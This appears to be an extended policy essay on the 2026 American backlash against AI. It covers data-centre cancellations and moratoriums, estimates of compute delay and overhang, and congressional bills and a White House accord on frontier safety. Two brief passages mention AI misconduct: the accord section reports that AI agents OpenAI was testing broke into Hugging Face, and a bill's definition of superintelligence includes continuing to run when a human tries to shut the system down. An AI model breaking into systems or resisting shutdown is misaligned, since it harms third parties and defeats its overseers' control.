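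In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who saw them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. If anything, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms went up slightly.

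In the third experiment, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The similar impact ratings may mean that many participants did not take the existential threats literally.

The experiments are decent evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they can't settle the critics' larger complaint, which is partly about where journalists, funders and legislators put their attention.

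The reverse effect matters more for the backlash. Anger about bills and jobs might make people less concerned about catastrophe, or it might lead them to think about AI's other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi estimate the effects of extinction headlines, so their results don't show which happens. In the Annenberg surveys, demand for regulation stayed flat while opposition to data centres rose. This is an indirect hint, but support for regulation is only a rough guide to concern about catastrophe.

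## Whether blocking data centres slows frontier AI

When a town refuses a permit for a data centre, it slows frontier AI only if the refusal leaves a developer with less electricity, so that it runs fewer chips, has less compute for training and takes longer to build its next system. Companies can avoid this at every stage by building in another county or country, generating their own power, moving compute from serving customers to training, or finding methods that need less compute. Local opposition stopped many American projects in 2026, but it has so far done little to reduce the total capacity that forecasters expect.

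### How much building the opposition has stopped

Sustained local opposition ended plans for at least $260 billion of American data-centre investment between January and early October 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of that was cancelled in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

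Other counts are lower or measure something else. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae, which also tracks cancellations, found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, and put the lost investment at $64 billion. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and lists 75 in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. The same group counted 45 in the second quarter, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These two totals don't show how much construction was permanently lost, because a delayed project may still open a few months late.

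Local rules have multiplied too. *Blue blowout* (Sunnucks) cites a November count of 372 data-centre moratoriums and 43 permanent bans across the United States. More than 1,000 communities tried to introduce restrictions in 2026, according to Financial Times research reported in *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 pauses, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It covers only applications that were still incomplete on that date, and it exempts centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care (National Law Review, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). An AI developer might try to argue that training a model is research, though Hochul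 presumably didn't intend the exemption to cover that.

New York's data centre moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). But the state would not have hosted much of the AI boom anyway. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) reports that it had 148 data centres and only six more planned as of February.

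Texas matters far more, with 88.4 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity by Thomas's count in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or already imposed a pause, and together they account for 158.6 GW, or 41% of the national planned capacity.

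### Comparison with the capacity under construction

These pauses mostly apply to projects that haven't started. Thomas puts the capacity already under construction nationwide at 56.7 GW. It rose 48% between December and June despite the opposition, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

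Heatmap's dollar total is hard to compare with this, because an announced investment may or may not include the chips. If a gigawatt costs $10 billion for the building and its equipment, or $50 billion with chips, the $260 billion of cancelled investment would pay for between 5 and 26 GW. Even 5 GW is a lot of computing, but neither figure measures how much capacity the country will lose, because developers may build the same capacity elsewhere and some of the projects would have failed anyway.

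Estimates of delay are much smaller than the headline totals. In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW of projects in areas with local restrictions faced a delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until after the pause expired. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) stand by that conclusion for 2027, since roughly three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states is already under construction. They are less sure about 2028. They expect the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, close to 30% of it in Texas, and most of the national total is not yet under construction.

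Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives the most useful estimate for the longer term. If Texas, which lifted its permit freeze two weeks after the election, imposed a new one in January that lasted until September 2027, about 3 GW would open late. If the pauses continued for another year, more than 10 GW would be delayed, and the United States would have about 170 GW of capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a 4% reduction. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030.

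Rystad's forecast probably understates the effect of the backlash as a whole. It leaves out cancelled projects and assumes every delayed project still goes ahead. The 3 GW estimate also assumes officials clear the backlog about two months after a pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the delay would affect about 7 GW.

But most announced data centres were never likely to open, so counting every cancelled project as lost capacity would be a bigger mistake. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad expects them to complete 121 GW. Analysts at Bernstein judged only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible, the Hindustan Times reports. Ordinary construction problems are also a larger obstacle than the pauses. Rystad expects slow building to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year.

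### Cancelled projects and relocated ones

A cancelled project reduces compute only if the developer doesn't build an equivalent one elsewhere. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, and filed plans for four data-centre buildings there, but dropped them in October after residents objected. Under its deal with Loudoun County, it will never build data centres on that land (Freedom Bunker, *Data Center Alley Goes Dark*, 2026). The deal doesn't limit what Amazon builds elsewhere, so it is hard to tell whether the cancellation will leave the company with fewer chips.

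Developers also prepare for refusals by proposing more sites than they need. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), a note from the energy analysts Enverus, predicts that the backlash will lengthen the queue of proposals for this reason. If a company needs five sites and expects towns to reject half of its proposals, it has to propose ten. Five rejections then look like five lost data centres in a count of cancellations, although the company builds all five it needed. Enverus estimates that developers already hold land for 272 GW.

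Some developers stay at the same site after a data centre is rejected. Local opposition in Pennsylvania has halted or delayed more than a quarter of over 90 planned projects, but developers have kept pursuing one that had already been rejected. One resident said the developers offered households $10,000 each for their support, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*.

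President Trump and his interior secretary want to allow data centres on public land, partly to get round state and local opposition. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have proposed or endorsed bills to prevent this (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026), but Trump can veto them.

There is little sign yet of a large move abroad. Companies leased a record 18 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy DatacenterHawk in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). North America accounted for 13.5 GW, or nearly three-quarters, in the quarter when American cancellations peaked. Asia and the Pacific took 3.4 GW, Europe 1.1 GW and the Middle East 0.23 GW, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026).

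Relative to market size, though, leasing grew fastest in the Middle East and slowest in North America. Relocation would produce that pattern, but so would small markets growing quickly from a low base. The leasing figures also exclude data centres that technology companies own, so they could miss some relocation. If a project does move abroad, total compute may stay the same while the lead of the country it left shrinks. Projects that move may also face opposition, which Data Center Watch has started recording in Europe, Australia and South Africa as well.

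### Power, chips and training

Many developers have started building their own gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. But Thomas points out that a gas plant needs an air permit, and state officials often control those permits. About half of the planned capacity in Texas would generate some or all of its own power, and the state's permit freeze applied to those projects too. Over several years, however, rising grid charges will probably make on-site power more attractive.

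Chips are easier to move than buildings. Enverus estimates that leaving delivered hardware without power for a year costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt, whereas a developer spends under $1 million per megawatt before construction begins. A company that expects problems at a site therefore has good reason to abandon it early and send its chips somewhere with power. It could also replace old chips in its existing buildings with new ones that do more work per watt.

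Blocking a data centre has more effect when companies have little vacant space to use instead. Only 1.8% of the world's rental data-centre capacity was vacant in the third quarter, down from 3.5% a year earlier, according to InfoCom.

An AI company that gets less compute than it planned can still protect its training. Most of these companies also use chips to answer customers' requests, so they could raise prices, limit usage or postpone a product to free chips for researchers. This would cost them revenue they need to pay for later systems. Firms that already have a lot of capacity can do this more easily, but any company that believes its next system will decide who leads the industry may well accept a year of lost revenue.

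Opposition might slow data-centre construction more by frightening investors than by blocking permits. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that cancelled projects were "sapping confidence", according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*. The Hindustan Times notes that some leases also let customers withdraw if a data centre opens late, which could leave a builder with large debts and no tenant. Many such failures would reduce the money available even for sites that no town had opposed. But interest rates were rising at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the loss of confidence is due to local opposition.

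### How long the delay might be

Less hardware means a delay, but a shorter one than the size of the loss suggests, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Multiplying the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods gives what researchers call effective compute. If hardware for training grows by a factor of h each year and efficiency by a factor of e, the time needed for a 100-fold gain in effective compute is:

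T = ln 100 / ln(h × e)

Reasonable values for h and e come from two studies of past trends. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), writing for the research group Epoch AI, found the growth rate stated in their title, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means efficiency grows nearly threefold a year. The range was wide, from five to 14 months, so efficiency might be growing by 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The table also includes a sixfold gain, slightly above that range.

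| Case | Hardware growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to a 100-fold gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstruction | 5x | 3x | 1.7 | None |
| Obstruction halves the hardware factor | 2.5x | 3x | 2.3 | About 7 months |
| Fast efficiency gains, no obstruction | 5x | 6x | 1.4 | None |
| Fast efficiency gains, with obstruction | 2.5x | 6x | 1.7 | About 4 months |
| Obstruction also slows research | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5 | About 10 months |

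Each delay is relative to the matching case without obstruction. The first four rows assume that a hardware shortage doesn't slow efficiency gains. The last row allows for the possibility that it does, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Every row assumes that past trends continue and that obstruction takes effect immediately, although most of the data centres due in 2027 will open whatever voters do.

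A developer could shorten the seven-month delay to about three months by doubling the share of its compute that goes to training.

Halving the hardware factor is also a far more severe restriction than anything the backlash has achieved. After one year, developers would have half the training compute they would otherwise have had, and after 2.3 years they would have about a fifth. In Rystad's more pessimistic case, total capacity is 4% lower. If training compute fell in proportion, about five days of normal progress would make up the loss.

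The five-day estimate is probably too low, because the lost sites might be the ones that frontier developers wanted for training. Suppose training would have used a fifth of the 177 GW, and all 7 GW of lost capacity came from that share. Training compute would then be 20% lower, and the delay would be about a month.

Blocking data centres could matter more in future. Rystad's figures imply that US data centre capacity will be very roughly 80 GW at the end of 2026 and will then grow by around 30% a year until the end of 2029. Training compute can't grow fivefold each year for long if capacity grows that slowly. Better chips, longer training runs and giving training a larger share of capacity all help, but developers will eventually need much more power. If dangerous systems arrive only after that point, today's refusals could have a larger effect than the table suggests. But if they arrive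 in 2027 or 2028, developers will mostly train them in buildings already under construction.

Delaying frontier AI by many months would probably require something like a national moratorium. The National reports that analysts expect gridlock in the new Congress while Trump can veto its bills. Even a national ban on new construction would presumably let companies finish the 56.7 GW of data centres they have already started building.

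### Whether a delay creates an overhang

A delay could also make AI more dangerous by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that allows a sudden jump once the delay ends. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), six months after an open letter called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. She argued that hardware and methods would keep improving during a halt, so companies would scale up very quickly once it ended. Meanwhile, safety researchers would be stuck with older systems and learn less about the ones to come.

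The jump after a pause would at most bring developers to the level they would have reached without one, so the extra danger comes from getting there suddenly. A government could reduce that danger by raising the limit on training in small steps instead of removing it all at once. Companies would also order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, although customer demand would keep many factories busy.

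There is also some historical evidence against overhangs. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for technologies that jumped back to their earlier trend after a pause and found no clear case. This is mildly reassuring, but a frontier developer could switch thousands of chips from serving customers to a single training run, and few older technologies had such a large stock of parts that could be repurposed so easily.

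Belrose's argument applies much better to a limit on training than to a ban on building data centres. Suppose a government freezes the effective compute allowed in a training run for a year, counting better methods as well as more chips. If both keep improving at the rates in the first row of the table, a developer could train a system at the end of the year with 15 times as much effective compute as the limit had allowed.

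If obstruction instead halves hardware growth for a year, developers still train on whatever chips they can run and use each new method immediately. Their effective compute grows 7.5-fold, leaving them with half of what they would otherwise have had. Even if all the missing chips had been stockpiled and could then be used at once, effective compute would only double.

In practice it would be slower still. Idle chips are expensive, so companies are unlikely to store many, and a developer that finally gets its permit still has to spend months or years building. Rystad forecasts that most delayed capacity will open by the end of 2030, which looks like a gradual recovery. The main exception would be a ban that stopped nearly finished data centres from switching on, because dozens could then start up together when it ended.

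A construction ban leaves less of an overhang mainly because it slows AI less. A year of halved hardware growth would put developers only about three months behind. A training limit could delay them for the whole year, and a government that lifted it carefully could preserve much of that delay. So a training limit seems better for reducing catastrophic risk if a competent government enforces it on every leading developer. A badly planned ending would do less harm after a construction ban, which is some advantage when angry voters demanded the policy.

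However, one kind of overhang could outlast a construction ban. Companies that can't get more chips have a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, and they would keep any they found after the ban ended. If those methods spread, smaller groups could train dangerous systems with less hardware, and any later limit on training compute would be harder to enforce.

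## When public anger produces safety rules and when it produces erratic policy

Angry residents can stop a data centre with a zoning vote, but only a government can limit training runs or make developers test their systems. Several things have to happen before public anger leads to such a law. AI becomes a more prominent issue, and politicians compete to respond and take up a proposal, usually one that somebody has already written. If it passes, an agency has to turn it into detailed rules and enforce them. Any of these steps can go wrong, even when most voters want the law.

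### How anger becomes law

Politicians respond to an issue when they think they could lose their seats over it. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes the Republican memo that called data centres an anchor around Senator Jon Husted's neck. The memo predicted that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". Husted lost, and industry money did little to protect candidates elsewhere. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates, lost the only competitive race it entered, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

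But an election result doesn't show which law voters want. One voter may want cheaper electricity and another may fear human extinction, and their votes count equally against a senator who praised AI. A new member of Congress who wants to act on their anger needs a bill, and using an existing draft is much quicker than writing one. So the proposals available at that moment probably influence the law more than the average voter's reasons do.

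The incoming Congress already seems to be working this way. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans to combine his existing bills on electricity rates and secrecy agreements with proposals on water and land (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 2026). Many of the AI bills in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, date from before the election. Some proposals are less ready, such as a draft tax on data-centre revenue from Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the committee in charge of taxes. Its rate is still "to be determined" (Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*, 2026).

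The same thing happened with chip exports. In November a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, drew attention to its sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers responded by trying to put parts of four existing bills, none written in response to the scandal, into the annual defence bill.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks safety advocates should prepare for a much bigger shock. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he suggests that willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is today, and urges people to draft good laws while they still have time to think. The multiples are guesses, but his advice doesn't depend on them. He expects the legislators who join the debate after a shock to know less about AI, and the public to want restrictions on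 AI companies as an end in themselves. He guesses that better-informed groups will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence".

*Artificial Debates*, a blog that applies political science to AI, is more pessimistic about the result of such a moment. It argues that an opportunistic party will campaign to ban AI, because a ban is easier to sell than carefully managed rules. Its example is Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many people liked drinking. Prohibition is decent evidence that a blunt ban can become law. But thirteen years would be a very long delay in AI, so even a ban that a later government repealed could reduce the risk a lot if safety research continued in the meantime.

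### Whether public opinion is better at stopping things

Some people who want slower AI development welcome public hostility because they think public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages. People also tend to defend what they already have, which is partly why Republicans failed to repeal Obamacare in 2017. If AI policy works the same way, even a badly informed public will mostly prevent rash decisions, and its mistakes will do limited harm.

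Frontier AI keeps advancing when the government does nothing. Opponents can stop a new data centre by blocking its permit, but developers generally don't need permission to train a more powerful system, so anyone who wants to require safety tests has to get a new law passed. Public opinion therefore leads to caution mainly where developers need approval or where someone is trying to remove existing rules.

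The Senate's 2025 vote on state AI laws was a case of public anger producing erratic policy. A large budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks it worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

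Leicht's explanation is plausible, but the lopsided vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because few senators had anything to gain by defending the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. The vote suggests that widespread dislike of AI can defeat a proposal when well-placed politicians act on it. But it took place before AI was a major election issue, so it is little evidence of what much angrier voters would do.

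The moratorium's supporters had other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

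In Utah, the White House intervened before a law could pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed that large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a state House committee with no votes against it. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). So the 99–1 vote left states free to regulate AI, but it didn't protect the laws they had or help them pass new ones.

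The White House's opposition doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, though local issues may explain his win. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### How Texas changed course

Texas is the clearest case of anger producing erratic policy. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott was still courting data centre developers, who received generous financial incentives to build in the state. Opposition then grew, including among Republicans. Many Texans worried about water and electricity during a drought. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for state agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere he went saw data centres as a threat to their water.

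In August 2026 Abbott announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found some permits still going out, and that the state shut down the automatic system that issued them. Public Citizen's finding partly supports the complaint by Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, that the pause existed in name only. She promised a moratorium of her own, an end to the industry's tax breaks and a rule making developers pay their full electricity costs.

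Hinojosa won in November. Two weeks later, with Abbott still in office, Texas lifted the freeze. Within about two years, a company planning a data centre there could have met official encouragement, then a freeze with gaps, then no freeze but the prospect of a new one in January. Hinojosa's position isn't entirely clear either. She has also said she would block a permit if the project was a bad deal for Texans or residents had no say in it, which sounds more like judging each project than stopping them all.

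What other politicians will learn from Abbott's defeat is unclear. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks Abbott might have done better by taking a tougher line earlier, but doubts it would have saved him, given the size of the loss. Wiblin puts the Democratic margin in Texas at 11 points. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also turned against data centres late and lost his race for the Senate. Changing position late may be the worst choice politically, since it annoys the industry without convincing its opponents, but two defeats in a strong Democratic year aren't enough to show that.

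The freeze probably had little effect on catastrophic risk, because it was too short and too easy to get around to change developers' compute much. Uncertainty about further freezes might even make developers hurry, since a company that expects another one in January has good reason to get its permits in December.

### What Congress did about data centres

The first major national law on data centres after the midterms will probably make them easier to build. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, a month after voters had approved local restrictions almost everywhere they were on the ballot. The act requires data centres that use at least 20 megawatts to pay for the extra power and infrastructure they need, according to World Journal's *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sales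 between states, will set the rules.

But the law also speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. It gives opponents less time to challenge a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). It also makes it harder for federal agencies to revoke permits for projects already operating or under construction (Hindustan Times, *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*). The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) puts "faster permits" ahead of lower costs in its summary. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls the law a major boost to the AI boom.

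This is bad evidence that an angry public can stop things. Senators had already introduced the bill in September, and it offered relief from high electricity prices, which Democrats had campaigned on. Fifteen senators who sit with the Democrats voted for it, as did 46 House Democrats, against the wishes of their leaders in the House. Angus King, one of those senators, admitted that he disliked parts of it but called it "the bill that we can get right now", as quoted in TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026).

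Competition between the parties did improve the part about electricity costs. Before the election, the House passed a Republican bill that would only have made state regulators consider charging data centres for their power (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked it in September because they thought it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026). Less than three months later, they had a law that requires data centres to pay. So public anger can turn a symbolic measure into a binding one, at least on the subject people are angry about.

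If a delay would reduce catastrophic risk, the law is somewhat harmful. It doesn't regulate how developers test or control their systems, and it could bring them more compute sooner. Towns and states can presumably still refuse many projects under their own rules, so the law won't undo most of the local restrictions.

### Bills on frontier safety

Congress has more ambitious proposals on frontier AI, though none has become law. The furthest developed is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would require developers of the largest systems to report incidents and have independent auditors check their work. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a system's development, release or internal use if the system posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power could be especially valuable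 if Bostrom is right that a pause reduces risk most when it comes late.

The bill's treatment of state laws has changed along with the politics. A June draft from the same two members would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. She also wants developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

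Trahan's changes would probably do more to reduce catastrophic risk, but the bill may lose its Republican sponsor, Obernolte, because of them. Lau and colleagues report that he hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan might go ahead without him. So a big election win made a stronger bill possible but weakened the cross-party support it needs.

That support matters because of the president's veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If they all voted for a safety bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes and overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern.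 He suggests putting smaller measures into bills the president can't easily veto, such as the one that funds the armed forces.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, by banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring list some of the abilities the bill uses to define superintelligence, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. If just one of these abilities is enough, the ban could cover current AI, which already speeds up some AI research. Lawyers could settle whether a system must have one or all of them in an ordinary drafting process, but Congress might not notice the question if it passed the bill in the week after a disaster.

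More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI incidents as they happen. But incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. That dispute could affect how quickly these bills move, though voters are unlikely to follow it.

### The White House accord

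Trump opposes binding rules on how companies develop AI and chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

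AI incidents explain the accord's subject and timing better than public hostility does. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin believes these events did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter to Senate leaders that also started from the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts (ARI, 2026).

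By then Congress was already discussing binding rules. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one Senate draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty to take care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe systems, and overridden state AI laws. A voluntary accord let the White House respond without accepting any of this.

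Demand for regulation also stayed flat in the Annenberg surveys, so a rise in demand is unlikely to have prompted the accord. The accord is about auditors and internal controls, which most people angry about AI had not been asking for. But the second survey ended only days after the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents could have frightened voters later in the summer, and the White House could have been responding to that fear.

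Public hostility probably still made it harder for the president to do nothing, though it seems not to have been enough to produce binding rules. An election was five weeks away and his party was unpopular on AI, so he had good reason to show he was in control of it. If voters had liked and trusted AI companies, the incidents might have led to a weaker response.

Trump did accept a binding rule on data centres' electricity costs two months later, so he doesn't oppose all regulation of the industry. Voters were much more united about their bills than about any particular safety rule. The ARI letter had already argued that voluntary transparency wouldn't be enough without binding federal standards.

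### What makes a safety rule last

A safety rule is more likely to last if it requires something specific, has support in both parties, gives an agency the means to enforce it and can be updated as AI changes. The table applies these four conditions to the main American cases. The entries are judgements, and the FRONTIER Act may change again before Congress votes on it.

| Measure | Specific demand | Cross-party support | Enforcement | Room to revise |
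|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas permit freeze | Stop new permits, with no standard for restarting | Politicians in both parties wanted a pause | Weak, since some permits still went out | Too much, since the state dropped it within months |
| Federal rule on data-centre power costs | Large data centres pay for the power and grid they need | Yes | An established regulator | Probably good, since the regulator writes the details |
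| White House accord | Controls and auditors | Congress never voted on it | None in court | Companies can stop complying |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan would change it | Audits, incident reports and emergency powers | In doubt | Commerce Department | Depends on the final text |

The rule on electricity costs has the best prospects but does the least to reduce catastrophic risk. Its prospects are better because Congress already knew how to regulate electricity and had an agency to do it. Good safety rules are possible too, but auditing frontier AI needs specialists and a budget that the government would have to provide. Wiblin suggests starting by funding the federal body most likely to regulate AI, since Congress can put the money into a bill the president would struggle to veto.

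Being able to revise rules is especially important for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train systems with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If training efficiency keeps growing nearly threefold a year, a developer could match such a system two years later with about a ninth of the compute and fall outside the law. An agency with the power to lower the threshold could fix this quickly. If no agency had that power, Congress would have to pass another law, perhaps after the public had lost interest.

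Popular movements can make safety rules harder to revise. Leicht argues that people join a movement for particular demands and can see any change as a betrayal. He points out that a campaign built around a training limit of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, would now be demanding something unworkable. A movement could avoid some of this problem by demanding an agency with the power to set limits instead of a particular number, though that demand is harder to turn into a slogan.

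But the power to revise a rule can also be used to weaken it. Colorado had two years to improve its AI law and, according to EPIC, removed important protections instead. Companies affected by a rule keep lobbying after most voters have stopped paying attention, so a flexible law needs a safeguard against that lobbying. Congress could let an agency tighten a safety requirement on its own but require a public hearing and published evidence before the agency loosens one.

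## How stigma changes AI companies and the people who work for them

Public hostility could slow frontier AI development without new laws if it made people unwilling to work for AI companies, invest in them or do business with them. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made this argument in a 2023 essay on whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2043. He thought forecasters focused on how hard AGI was to build and assumed developers would keep getting staff and money.

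### Miller's argument

Miller expected AI to harm or disgust so many people, for example by taking their jobs, that the public would come to see it as evil. The stigma would then spread to everyone connected with it. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable to stigma because they were used to admiration. They would face disapproval from friends, partners and parents, and many would leave the field, since they could earn good money in cybersecurity or video games instead. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. Law firms, banks and hardware suppliers would drop AI companies to protect their own reputations.

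Miller's historical comparisons are mostly cases where stigma helped to produce a law. Horror at mustard gas in the First World War made it fairly easy for countries to ban chemical weapons. Disgust at human cloning in the 1990s led governments to ban it and scientists to adopt a norm against attempting it. Conversely, Americans gradually stopped disapproving of cannabis after the 1960s, and many states legalised it. These cases support his claim that disapproval makes a ban easier to pass and enforce, but they are weak evidence that disapproval could stop a technology by itself.

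One reader objected that AI promises far larger profits than cloning did. AI is also harder to single out, because companies throughout the economy use computing power and there is no agreed definition of "doing AI". Miller replied that AGI's benefits were speculative, and that people who saw AI as evil wouldn't believe in them. But a developer doesn't need the public to believe in those benefits as long as its customers keep paying.

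Another reader expected at least one government to treat AGI as a matter of national security, and Miller answered that only the United States was a serious contender. That answer is out of date, since Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies. A third reader predicted that outrage over the misuse of ordinary AI products would be too poorly targeted to slow AGI much. The data-centre votes of 2026 mostly fit that prediction.

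### Money and recruits in 2026

Investors haven't behaved as Miller expected. About two weeks after the midterms, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Its value fell to $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading. Some of that fall could reflect worries about the backlash, but investors who buy shares at that valuation aren't shunning the company.

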